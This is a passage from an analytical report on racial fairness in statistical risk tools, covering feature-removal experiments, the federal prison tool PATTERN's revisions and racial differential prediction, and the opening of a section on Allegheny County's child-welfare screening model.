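Developers of criminal justice tools nearly always leave race out. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie surveyed eight commonly used tools, including COMPAS, and found that none uses race as a feature. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race was highly predictive of reoffending, but excluded it because it was "standing in" for things like poverty and poor schools, and accepted some loss of accuracy. All eight tools still use past offences, the current charge or past crime in an area, which tend to vary with race. The experiments below go further by stripping racial information out of the other features, or dropping features that act as proxies, and measuring how much accuracy is lost.

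### Giving every race the same distribution of features

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, used six features from the Broward County records: age, sex, adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. All six were statistically related to race. A model fitted to them without race still predicted much higher risks of rearrest for Black defendants than for other defendants.

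Their remedy is to change the features themselves, so that no feature or combination of features carries information about race. For a single feature it works like this:

1. Find where the person ranks among people of their own race.
2. Replace their value with the value at that same rank among all defendants.

Suppose four prior offences put a Black defendant at the 70th percentile of Black defendants, and two put a white defendant at the 70th percentile of white defendants. If the 70th percentile for all defendants is three, the method records both defendants as having three. When many people share a value, the method draws each person's rank at random. If 40% of white defendants have no prior offences, each of them gets a random rank in the bottom 40%.

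The method adjusts the features in sequence, ranking each person among people of the same race who are also alike on the features already adjusted. If it adjusted each feature separately, combinations of features could still predict race. For example, suppose the young defendants have the long records in one group and the old defendants have them in the other. Age and record length could each have the same distribution in both groups, and yet a young person with a long record would almost certainly belong to the first. Because the method uses random draws, Johndrow and Lum repeat the process many times and average the predictions.

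The adjustment made the distributions of predicted risk nearly identical across races. AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71. The errors changed much more than that:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, race left out | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, features adjusted | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Flagged people rearrested, race left out | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Flagged people rearrested, features adjusted | 75% | 63% | 65% |

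Among white defendants with no new arrest, the share flagged rose by nine percentage points and is now higher than the share among Black defendants. White defendants who were rearrested also became more likely to be flagged. The two increases partly cancel out in the overall ranking, so AUC fell by only 0.01 despite the large change in who is wrongly flagged.

The adjustment also changed what a flag meant. Before it, flagged Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than flagged white defendants. Afterwards, the gap was 12 points. A gap like this is unavoidable when recorded base rates differ between groups but scores don't.

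Johndrow and Lum reply that uneven policing makes rearrest the wrong measure for both comparisons. Without good evidence on how actual reoffending differs by race, they think it is most reasonable to assume that it doesn't. This is a strong assumption, and if some of the recorded difference is real, the adjusted model overstates the risk of white defendants and understates the risk of Black defendants.

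The method also needs each defendant's race when scoring them, because race determines whom they are ranked against. Two people with identical records but different races can get different scores. The method would probably face the same objection in an American court as the race-specific thresholds in the Broward simulations.

### Fitting with race, scoring without it

Under Yang and Dobbie's narrower standard, Black and white defendants may have different average scores, as long as two people with the same record get the same score and the weight on each feature doesn't include any of the effect of race.

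They illustrate the hidden allowance with 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black. The counts below follow from the percentages they give:

| | Missed court | Appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Black, criminal record | 35 | 5 |
| Black, no record | 5 | 5 |
| White, criminal record | 10 | 5 |
| White, no record | 0 | 35 |

A linear model fitted with both features gives

risk = 0.038 + 0.541 × record + 0.330 × Black

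Yang and Dobbie call the last term the direct effect of race. If the developer drops race and refits the model, the weight on a record rises from 0.541 to 0.707. People with a record are about 50 percentage points more likely to be Black than people without one, so 0.330 × 0.50, or about 0.17, of the weight on race shifts to the record. This extra weight is the proxy effect, and it also counts against white defendants with a record.

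Dropping every feature correlated with race would also remove the proxy effect, but it may leave no features in criminal justice data. Yang and Dobbie propose two alternatives.

The first, "colorblinding inputs", fits the model with race included, so the weight on a record stays at 0.541. It then scores everyone using the average value for race, here 0.5, which adds 0.165 to each person's risk.

The second, "minorities as whites", fits the model on white defendants only and applies it to everybody. In the example, a record raises a white defendant's risk by 0.667, so the model uses that weight for all defendants. It is fitted on white defendants because biased policing may distort their records and outcomes less.

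| Model | Risk with no record | Risk with a record | Black-white gap in average risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 4% white, 37% Black | 58% white, 91% Black | 60 points | 0.91 |
| Race dropped | 11% | 82% | 35 points | 0.85 |
| Colorblinding inputs | 20% | 74% | 27 points | 0.85 |
| Minorities as whites | 0% | 67% | 33 points | 0.85 |

The last three models have exactly the same AUC because they all use a single feature to rank people, placing those with a record above those without one. But if a court detains anyone whose predicted risk is above 75%, the model that simply drops race leads it to detain all 55 people with a record, 40 of whom are Black. Under either of the other two models, it detains nobody.

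The race-blind models also get each group's average outcome wrong. In this example, 80% of the Black defendants missed court, but the minorities-as-whites model predicts 53%. Whether that is a fault depends on whether missed court dates are recorded fairly.

### The New York pretrial data

Yang and Dobbie ran their test on data from New York City arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. They kept only cases in which a court released a Black or white man before trial, which left 264,379 cases, about three quarters with Black defendants. The outcome they predicted was a missed court date, which happened in 16% of cases with Black defendants and 10% of cases with white defendants. Their features resemble those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool: age, current charge, past convictions, past missed court dates and the average income of the county of arrest.

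All of these features were correlated with race. With everything else equal, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted risk. Dropping race changed some of the other weights. A drunk-driving charge, for example, lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the full model and by 7.2 points without race, because white defendants face that charge more often.

The share of variation that the model explained (R²) fell only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.3%. Neither of the two new methods can exceed 4.3% on the same data, because a regression without race already picks the weights that give the smallest squared error. Removing the proxy effect must therefore reduce the fit further, though in data like these the reduction is unlikely to be large.

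They then simulated releasing defendants in order of risk, starting with the lowest, and compared the models at every possible release rate. At each rate, Black defendants made up the smallest share of those released under the model that uses race. They conclude that both new methods "substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained" compared with commonly used tools.

The published averages and weights suggest a more modest effect, at least on average scores. A model with race reproduces the full gap of about 6 points between Black and white defendants. By a rough calculation, dropping race reduces the gap to about 2.4 points, and either of the new methods reduces it to about 2.1. Most of the reduction comes from dropping race, which existing tools have already done, and correcting for proxies adds about a third of a point. That can still change a fair number of decisions if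 many defendants are close to the cutoff.

Minorities-as-whites predicts an average risk of about 12% for the Black defendants, but 16% of them missed court. If a court used a fixed risk cutoff rather than a fixed release rate, more of them would therefore fall below the cutoff, wherever it was set.

Both methods use race while fitting the model, and some legal scholars consider that a form of explicit discrimination. Yang and Dobbie argue that it should be lawful because a defendant's own race never changes their score. As far as they know, nobody uses either method in practice.

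### What a defendant's neighbourhood adds

Home address is a standard example of a proxy for race, and Broward County is highly segregated. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, matched 4,775 male defendants to their census tracts, small areas for which the US census publishes statistics. The average Black defendant lived in a tract that was 61% Black, compared with 23% for the average white defendant.

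The COMPAS formula is secret, so Jabri couldn't refit it without neighbourhood data. The workaround had three steps.

1. In half of the data, regress the COMPAS score on criminal history, age and five facts about the tract: the shares of residents who are Black, Hispanic, poor, degree-holders and in the labour force.
2. In the other half, subtract the part of each score that the tract facts account for.
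3. Flag the same number of people as COMPAS does, and compare the errors.

| | COMPAS | Neighbourhood part subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all defendants | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct, Black defendants | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct, white defendants | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 21.9% | 27.1% |

Neighbourhood information improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and widened the racial gap in false positive rates from about 20 points to about 29. It made predictions slightly worse for Black defendants and better for white ones. It also helped white defendants who reoffended avoid being flagged, as COMPAS missed 54% of them with the neighbourhood information and 49% without it.

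The test half contained at most 2,400 men, so a difference of 0.3 points is about seven people and could easily be chance. The changes in false positive rates amount to a few dozen people and are a little less likely to be chance.

Jabri found the same imbalance in the scores themselves. The tract facts accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in COMPAS scores that the regression explained, but 21% of the gap between the average Black and white scores. When Jabri fitted new models to predict rearrest, adding the tract facts barely changed their fit to new data, while removing age or prior offences cut the measure of fit by more than a third.

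The subtraction is the weak point, because Jabri had no access to the COMPAS answers about friends, drug use and employment. If those answers vary with neighbourhood, as they probably do, the subtraction attributes part of their effect on the score to the tract facts. The result shows what happens when everything that varies with neighbourhood is removed from the score, which may be more than a developer would remove by deleting a question about the area.

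### Features the public considers unfair, and features worth adding

Jabri singles out neighbourhood partly because defendants may have little control over where they live. Other features are open to similar complaints. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) surveyed online workers about the features in two datasets, the Broward records and New York police stops. They asked whether using a feature was fair at all, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made outcomes more unequal between groups.

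They then rated each possible model by the share of respondents who accepted all its features, and looked for the most accurate model at each level of approval. Accuracy fell as they required more approval, and they concluded that some loss was unavoidable. Choosing features this way made the outcomes only slightly less fair.

This is a demanding standard, because a respondent who objects to even one feature rejects the model. If 90% of people accept each of ten features and their objections are unrelated, only 35% accept all ten. A model that most people would approve of is therefore likely to have few features, and such models tend to be less accurate, whatever the reason for dropping the other features.

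The opposite approach is to add features. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, start from a model whose AUC is lower for one group than for another and look for the extra feature that would most help the group with the lower AUC. Their procedure needs only a few summary statistics about each candidate feature, so an agency can choose one before collecting the full data.

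In a made-up example, a model has an AUC of 0.76 for the majority and 0.64 for a minority, and the agency can add only one more feature. Feature X separates people with the event from people without it by 0.8 standard deviations in the majority and by 0.2 in the minority. Feature Y does the reverse. If the features are bell-shaped and unrelated, and the model uses separate weights for each group, adding X gives AUCs of 0.82 for the majority and 0.65 for the minority, while adding Y gives 0.76 and 0.75. An agency that looks only at overall AUC will pick X if the majority is large enough, even though Y would nearly close the gap without making predictions worse for either group.

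A drawback of adding features is that someone has to collect the data, often by asking more questions of the group already under more scrutiny. Adding features also addresses only one kind of unfairness, a difference in AUC between groups. COMPAS had nearly equal AUCs for Black and white defendants in Broward County, so there would have been nothing for this method to fix there.

### Mortgage applications and a measure built on ranked errors

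Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, ran a feature-removal test on 446,902 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2017. The models predicted whether the lender denied the loan, which happened in 18% of cases. Atif and Giudici divided applicants into a racial majority of 91% and a minority of 9%, and left race out of all their models.

Their fairness measure, rank graduation fairness (RGF), compares where each group's prediction errors fall. An applicant's error is the distance between the predicted chance of denial and what happened, so someone with a predicted chance of 0.3 who got the loan has an error of 0.3. The calculation goes as follows:

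1. Rank all applicants from the smallest error to the largest.
2. Move up the ranking and add up each group's errors as a share of everyone's total.
3. Spread the rest of the total evenly along the ranking, so that both groups' running totals end at 1.
4. Add up the distances between the two running totals. Divide by a benchmark for how unequal the errors are overall, and subtract the result from 1.

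The benchmark is the distance between the running total of all errors counted from the smallest up and the same total counted from the largest down. Take four applicants with errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, where the first and third belong to group A and the others to group B:

| Applicants counted | A's running total | B's running total | Distance | Benchmark distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
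| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The distances add up to 0.5 and the benchmark to 1, so RGF is 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that the two groups' errors build up in the same way.

Unlike a false positive rate, RGF needs no threshold, but it can rise when a model becomes less fair if one group is much smaller than the other. Atif and Giudici simulated a population with a 10% minority and added noise to the minority's predictions. In the logistic regression, the minority's average error doubled, yet RGF rose from 0.59 to 0.72, which would normally indicate a fairer model.

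They therefore pair it with a test that subtracts the distance that the group sizes alone would produce, squares the remainders, and sums them. They then shuffle the race labels 2,000 times to see how large this statistic gets by chance. In the simulation, the test gave the right answer for all four types of model. On the mortgage data, all four models failed it, with the lowest p-value that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

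Atif and Giudici then removed one feature at a time and refitted. Removing the purpose of the loan raised RGF most in every model:

| Model | AUC with all features | Change in AUC | RGF before and after | Test statistic before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.679 | −0.076 | 0.663, 0.690 | 78.6, 137.4 |
| Random forest | 0.735 | −0.054 | 0.671, 0.754 | 19.4, 40.9 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.736 | −0.051 | 0.657, 0.670 | 72.7, 93.6 |
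| Neural network | 0.730 | −0.056 | 0.656, 0.673 | 70.3, 90.0 |

The test statistic in the last column, which corrects for group size, got worse in all four models and more than doubled in one. This makes it hard to accept their interpretation that fairness improved considerably, with a real loss of accuracy and some unfairness left over. Since RGF is unreliable in this situation, removing loan purpose may well have lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 and made the disparity larger.

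Their figures for another feature, the minority population of the applicant's neighbourhood, look more promising. Removing it changed AUC by 0.003 or less. The test statistic fell in three of the four models (from 19.4 to 12.5 in the random forest) and rose slightly in the neural network. RGF also fell in those three models, so a lender who relied on it would have kept the feature. This fits Jabri's finding that neighbourhood contributes little to accuracy but much to the gap between groups.

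Removing features did not make any model pass the test, and it's doubtful that it could. Atif and Giudici also repeated the analysis with equal numbers from each group, and the change in the overall denial rate implies that lenders denied about 17% of majority applicants and 31% of minority applicants. If a model predicted each applicant's chance of denial as their group's denial rate, its average error would be 0.28 for the majority and 0.43 for the minority, because an event with a 31% chance is harder to predict than one with a 17% chance. Even a well-calibrated model can therefore fail the test, and with over 130,000 applicants in the test set, a very small difference in error between the groups is enough.

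### Why the losses differ

How much predictive performance a model loses when a feature is removed depends largely on whether other features carry similar information. Removing loan purpose hurt prediction considerably because nothing else in the mortgage data records what the money is for. Removing a neighbourhood's racial makeup had little effect because income, loan size and local housing figures cover much of the same ground. In work on credit scoring cited by Atif and Giudici, Hurlin and colleagues (2026) found that refitting without a suspect feature often fails to restore fairness because correlated features take its place. They sometimes did better by suppressing the feature's effect inside the fitted model, which is similar to what Yang and Dobbie do with race.

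The size of the base-rate gap between groups limits how much race can contribute to a model's AUC. A model that used only race would have an AUC of about 0.56 in ProPublica's Broward data and about 0.54 in the New York data. There is little ranking power to lose, so Johndrow and Lum could remove nearly all information about race and lower AUC by just 0.01. In Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical population, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other miss court, race alone has an AUC of 0.80 and dropping it lowers the model's AUC by 0.06.

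All of these losses are also measured against recorded outcomes, and the records differ in quality. Courts record missed court dates themselves, and these records depend less on police patrols than records of new arrests do, so the New York result is easier to interpret than the two from Broward County. Jabri's neighbourhood data resemble the case Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn about, where a feature predicts arrests partly because it shows where the police are. If so, including neighbourhood could make predictions of crime less accurate, even though it adds 0.3 points of accuracy in predicting arrests.

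The mortgage outcome is even further from what a lender needs to know. It records what lenders decided in 2017, including any discrimination in those decisions. A model that loses 0.05 of AUC on this task predicts those decisions less well, but the loss doesn't show whether it would be worse at identifying applicants who will repay.

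## The US federal prison tool PATTERN: two questions dropped for about one per cent of accuracy

The experiments described so far used old records and did not affect anyone's sentence. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice removed two questions from a risk model just before federal prisons started using it. The model, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), was created under the First Step Act, a 2018 law that requires the Federal Bureau of Prisons to rate everyone in its custody as a minimum, low, medium or high risk of recidivism.

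### What a risk level decides

In PATTERN, general recidivism means any new arrest within three years of release, except for most traffic offences, or any return to federal prison. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for a violent offence. Each outcome has separate scales for men and women, so there are four tools.

Each tool adds up points. On the men's general tool, a man under 26 starts with 35 points and a man over 60 with none. A criminal record can add as many as 40, and completing 11 or more prison programmes takes off 12. A total of 5 or less is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and anything higher is high. A man aged 26 to 29 starts with 28 points and can lose at most 22, so no man under 30 can reach the minimum level.

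The Bureau uses the higher of a person's two risk levels. It then treats minimum and low as one group, and medium and high as another. The National Institute of Justice, the Department's research agency, checked the model on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 (*2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, 2024). 47% of the men and 80% of the women were in the minimum and low group.

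Eligible people earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they are in the lower-risk group and their risk hasn't risen over two assessments. Over a year the difference is about two months. Credits allow an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement. Up to 12 months can also go towards earlier supervised release, a period of supervision after prison, according to The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022). People rated medium or high must petition the warden before they can use any credits, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. The line between low and medium therefore affects both how fast people earn credits and whether they must petition to use them.

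### The two questions and the missing 0.01

After the first version came out in July 2019, civil rights groups and others told the Department that PATTERN might perpetuate racial disparities. In response, as the Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) explains, the Department removed two items that might be associated with bias:

- age at first arrest or conviction
- voluntary surrender, meaning that a person reported to prison on their own instead of arriving in custody

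The worry is understandable, because heavy policing of a neighbourhood can lower the age at which its residents are first arrested, and only someone who is free before their sentence begins can surrender voluntarily.

The Department put the loss of predictive accuracy at "approximately one percent". It considered this acceptable, as did the independent committee advising it. These are the AUCs before and after the revision:

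| Tool | Everyone | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.80 to 0.79 | 0.81 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.78 | 0.83 to 0.82 |
| Men, violent | 0.77 to 0.77 | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.75 | 0.78 to 0.78 | 0.82 to 0.82 |
| Women, general | 0.79 to 0.78 | 0.79 to 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.81 to 0.80 |
| Women, violent | 0.78 to 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.75 | 0.80 to 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.75 | 0.81 to 0.80 |

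"One per cent" seems to mean a fall of 0.01 in AUC, as on the men's general tool. This is a net increase of one wrongly ordered pair in every 100. The tool's AUC had been 0.30 above guessing, so it lost about 3% of that lead. Because the figures are rounded, an AUC reported as falling from 0.80 to 0.79 may have fallen by almost nothing or by almost 0.02.

The figure also reflects other changes the Department made in the same revision, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the two questions. The Department added items for how long a person had gone without breaking prison rules, and stopped counting infractions from earlier sentences. It counted more kinds of programme, merged the items on vocational courses and prison factory work, and dropped the severity of the offence from the violence tools. If the new items raised AUC by 0.01, the removals lowered it by 0.02. To isolate the effect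 of the two questions, the Department would have had to refit the same model with and without them, and its update doesn't include that test.

The update also does not report how many people changed risk level. A later correction to the model suggests that the number could have been large. Consultants who reviewed the model found errors in the data behind it. For example, each day of work in a prison factory had counted as a separate completed programme. When they refitted the model on corrected data, 37 of the 60 item weights changed, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). They then scored everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 with both versions. About 11% of men and 10% of women got a different risk level, and more than 4% of each moved between the lower and higher groups.

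The AUCs changed little with the correction. They ranged from 0.77 to 0.79 across the four tools before it, and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the final corrected version, which the consultants also tested on people released more recently. So AUC can change by only about 0.01 while one person in ten gets a new risk level.

Hand scoring caused even more disagreement. For over 20% of people in custody, the risk level staff had recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the same file. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

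A large racial gap in scores remains without the two questions. Among people released in the year to September 2019, Black men averaged 42.8 points on the general tool and white men 29.8. Criminal history accounts for about 6.6 points of the 13-point gap. The shortest kind of record, which adds no points, was held by 12% of Black men and 33% of white men. Current age accounts for about another 4.1 points, since the Black men were younger. These estimates come from multiplying the points for each answer by the share of men in each group who gave it.

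### "Neutral" by AUC

The Department also used AUC to respond to claims that PATTERN was biased. It called PATTERN a "neutral assessment tool" because the AUCs were nearly equal across races.

The AUCs weren't very equal. On the men's violence tool, AUC was 0.75 for Black men and 0.80 for white men, a gap five times as large as the loss the Department had just accepted. But even identical AUCs wouldn't have supported the claim, because AUC within a group doesn't change when all the group's scores shift by the same amount. Adding ten points to every Black man's score wouldn't change the AUC within either race, but many of those men would lose the extra credit.

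To find out whether a score means the same thing for everyone, you have to compare people of different races who have the same score. The First Step Act requires a yearly check of PATTERN's accuracy and racial neutrality, and the consultants who carry it out make this comparison.

### The test for differential prediction

The consultants fit four logistic regressions for each tool:

1. Predict recidivism from race alone.
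2. Predict it from the PATTERN score alone.
3. Predict it from the score and race together.
4. Add an interaction, which lets the effect of race vary with the score.

The third regression matters most. It has the form

log-odds of recidivism = a + b × score + c

where c is zero for white people and takes a separate value for each other group. If a score means the same for every race, each c should be close to zero. A negative c means that people in that group reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so PATTERN overpredicts their risk relative to white people. A positive c means that it underpredicts.

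For Black men on the general tool, the regression gives an odds ratio of 0.71 compared with white men with the same score. If half of white men with a certain score reoffend (odds of 1 to 1), Black men with that score have a risk of about 42% (odds of 0.71 to 1). The gap in risk is smaller for scores near either end of the scale. To get a single figure, the consultants calculate an average marginal effect. They use the model to predict each person's risk twice, once as if the person were white and once as if the person were Black, with the score unchanged, and then average the differences.

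These are the effects for people released in the year to September 2019, in percentage points relative to white people with the same score:

| | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

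*Not statistically significant at the 5% level. The sample had only 96 Asian women.

PATTERN's general tools overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and underpredict it for Native Americans. The violence tools underpredict risk for Black people. These errors occur despite AUCs that the National Institute of Justice considers strong. For men, the AUCs are 0.775 on the general tool and 0.770 on the violence tool. For women, they are 0.776 and 0.745.

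The agency's own counts show what the effects mean in practice. The table gives the share of men at each general risk level who reoffended within three years:

| General risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low reoffended slightly more often than Black men rated medium. On the general tool, only the first group's rating is low enough for extra credit.

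Among men who did not reoffend, the general tool put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the higher group. That ratio, 2.14, is similar to the one in Broward County, but its components differ. Chouldechova's identity splits it into factors of 1.32 from the difference in base rates, 1.23 from the higher true positive rate among Black men, and 1.32 from the lower positive predictive value for Black men. In Broward County the last factor was 0.85, because flagged Black defendants had a new arrest slightly more often than flagged white defendants. Northpointe could therefore reply that a flag meant much the same for both races, but the Department can't say that about PATTERN's general tool, since 66% of Black men in its higher group reoffended, compared with 72% of white men.

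For Black men, it looks more like the tool went out of date than that the Department was wrong in 2020. The consultants found no significant overprediction among Black men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, the years the developers had used to validate PATTERN. Overprediction was 2 points for those released in 2016, 3 points for 2017, and 6.6 for 2019. The developers had fitted the model to people released between 2009 and 2013, and the National Institute of Justice suggests that changes in arrest rates since then may have contributed. Going out of date doesn't explain the result for Black women, whose risk PATTERN overpredicted even in the data used to build it. The consultants also ran the test on the version the Department had called neutral, and got much the same results as for its replacement.

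Since the outcome measured is arrest, uneven policing could distort these effects in either direction, as in Broward County. The violence tools have the same problem because they count weapons offences, which police often discover by searching people. The underprediction for Black men may therefore partly reflect whom the police search.

### Should breaking the rules of release count?

Some critics wanted the Department of Justice to stop counting violations of supervised release as recidivism. They argued that courts more readily send Black and Hispanic people back to prison for these violations. The Department answered that leaving the violations out would increase the racial disparity and make the tool less accurate.

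The Department's evidence was the share of people released from fiscal 2009 to 2015 whose only recidivism was such a violation: 7.9% of white people, 7.3% of Black people and 7.5% of Hispanic people. These are the right people to look at, because anyone who also had a new arrest would count as a recidivist either way. Removing the violations would lower the white recidivism rate by 7.9 points and the Black rate by 7.3. The gap between them would widen, as the Department said, but only by 0.6 points.

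For the remaining group, Asian and Native American people combined, the figure was 13.8%. Leaving out the violations would lower this group's recorded recidivism by nearly six points more than white people's. The Department's argument covers only the other three groups. The table also doesn't show whether courts treat the same behaviour alike. Violation rates could be equal despite bias if one group breaks the rules less often but faces harsher enforcement.

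### Moving the cut points

In April 2022 the attorney general adopted the corrected model, version 1.3, and changed the cut points on the general tools. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that the Justice Department believed the new version by itself would neither worsen nor solve the racial bias. The new cut points were meant to reduce it. On the men's general tool, the upper limit for low risk rose from 30 points in the previous version to 39, although the points for some answers also changed.

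The same cut points apply to every race, but raising them helps Black men more because a larger share of them have scores close to the cut points. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, raising the limit for low risk by one point moves about 2.0% of Black men and 1.5% of white men from medium to low risk. That is around 600 of the 35,136 men of all races in the 2019 sample.

According to the National Institute of Justice, moving the cutoff between risk categories reduced the tool's racial impact. Its review doesn't say how many people changed risk category. AUC can't show the effect, because the scores stayed the same. For the same reason, the change didn't affect differential prediction.

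A person needs a low level on both the general and violence tools to join the lower group, and the attorney general did not change the violence tools, as NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners* notes. The men's violence tool rates 56% of Black men medium or high, compared with 35% of white men. No more than 44% of Black men can therefore qualify for the extra credit, whatever the general tool's cut points.

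Calibrating the violence tool so that a score means the same risk for each race wouldn't fix this. Among men it rated high risk, 43% of Black men and 32% of white men had a new violent arrest, so calibration would raise Black men's scores relative to white men's and put more Black men above the cutoff. Correcting the other tool would help Black men, but the published figures don't show which effect would be larger.

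### The case against PATTERN and the case for it

Critics of PATTERN object to more than its calibration. The ACLU's *PATTERN Public Comment* describes several layers of bias, each building on the last: errors in the tool and its definition of recidivism, then the choice of items and points, and finally the statistical measures of fairness. On this view, debating whether PATTERN meets a statistical definition of fairness makes little sense until the Department of Justice has dealt with the earlier layers. The Leadership Conference's *Comment Letter to Department of Justice* warns that the tool could write existing racial and gender disparities into law indefinitely. The letter discourages the use of such tools in general but asks for safeguards where agencies use them anyway.

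The ACLU's ordering has some merit, because criminal history accounts for half of the points gap between Black and white men. If arrests and convictions partly reflect where police patrol, a test that compares scores with later arrests may fail to detect the bias, because the bias affects both the scores and the arrests.

By contrast, *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* (Stimson, 2020), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, treats the assessment system as a central part of a reform that both parties supported. The most detailed defence is in the official reviews, which argue that some group differences in scores may reflect real differences in risk, and that no tool can meet every definition of fairness when base rates differ. Meeting a definition of fairness across five racial and ethnic groups at once is also harder than meeting it across the two that most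 research considers.

People can also lower their PATTERN scores. Between their first and last assessments, 30.5% of men moved to a lower general risk level and only 3.0% to a higher one. Those who moved down had a recidivism rate of 35.5%, compared with 47.4% for those who stayed at the same level. Getting older explains about a third of the average fall in men's general scores, so most of the fall comes from things like finishing programmes and staying out of trouble.

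That is an advantage over a tool built only on a person's past. But scores fell by an average of 7.5 points, and a long criminal record adds 40. Access to programmes is also uneven. In the 2019 sample, 45% of people had completed none of the programmes that count towards the score, and GAO found that few people in more recent years were able to complete the programmes and activities the law calls for.

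### A penalty for unfairness

The consultants have since tried building fairness into the model. In November 2025, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, presented a version of PATTERN fitted with a penalty for differential prediction. An ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Theirs picks the weights that minimise

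−2 × log-likelihood + λ × F

F measures how far apart two curves are, one showing how recidivism rises with the score among Black people and the other among white people. λ sets how much accuracy can be lost to bring the curves closer together. The fitting procedure uses race, but the finished score doesn't, as in Yang and Dobbie's methods.

Left to itself, such a model may find odd ways to be fair, such as lowering a person's risk for having a more serious record. Hester and colleagues therefore require that a worse record always raises the score and that taking part in more programmes always lowers it. They report better calibration within each race, at this cost in AUC:

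| Model | Everyone | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current PATTERN | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The new model's overall AUC loss is 0.01, the same as for the men's general tool in the 2020 revision. That revision removed two questions that looked unfair, but the overprediction for Black women remained. The new model directly addresses this overprediction, which reviews have repeatedly found.

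Hester and colleagues add that forcing perfect calibration would leave a perfectly fair but useless model that gives everyone the same baseline risk. But that model would not be well calibrated by their own definition, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. If all men had the same score, 50% of the Black men and 43% of the white men would reoffend.

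As of January 2026 the Bureau was still using version 1.3. The other proposed remedy is to predict reconviction instead of rearrest, which would exclude arrests that don't lead to a conviction. The Department rejected this in 2020 because it estimated that half of the reconviction data was missing, and because a trial can end long after the three-year window closes. In 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect better records, but GAO reports that it is too soon to tell whether researchers will be able to use them.

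The latest revalidation was still the one from August 2024. Everyone in it left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the consultants calculated their scores afterwards from old files. The next review was due to cover people released in the year to September 2020, the first who could have earned extra credit because of their scores. GAO also found that the Bureau generally applied people's credits towards supervised release but did not apply all of them towards halfway houses and home confinement, so a low score doesn't guarantee an earlier move to either. The Department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, and GAO has recommended that Congress consider extending it.

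## The Allegheny child-welfare model: removing probation, health and benefits records

Researchers tested the effect of removing contested records from a child welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. They refitted the model several times, leaving out a different group of records each time, and AUC barely fell. This was a cleaner test than the revision of PATTERN, because the Department of Justice changed other items when it dropped two questions, so the effect of dropping them can't be separated from the effect of the other changes.

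The model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced it in August 2016 and still uses it, according to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

### From a phone call to a score

The process starts when someone calls the county's hotline about a child. If the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, state law requires an investigation. The county calls all other reports general protective service referrals. They made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). For these, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator or dismiss the report, and this is where the tool comes in:

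1. The screener enters everyone named in the report, and the county's data warehouse supplies their records.
2. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.
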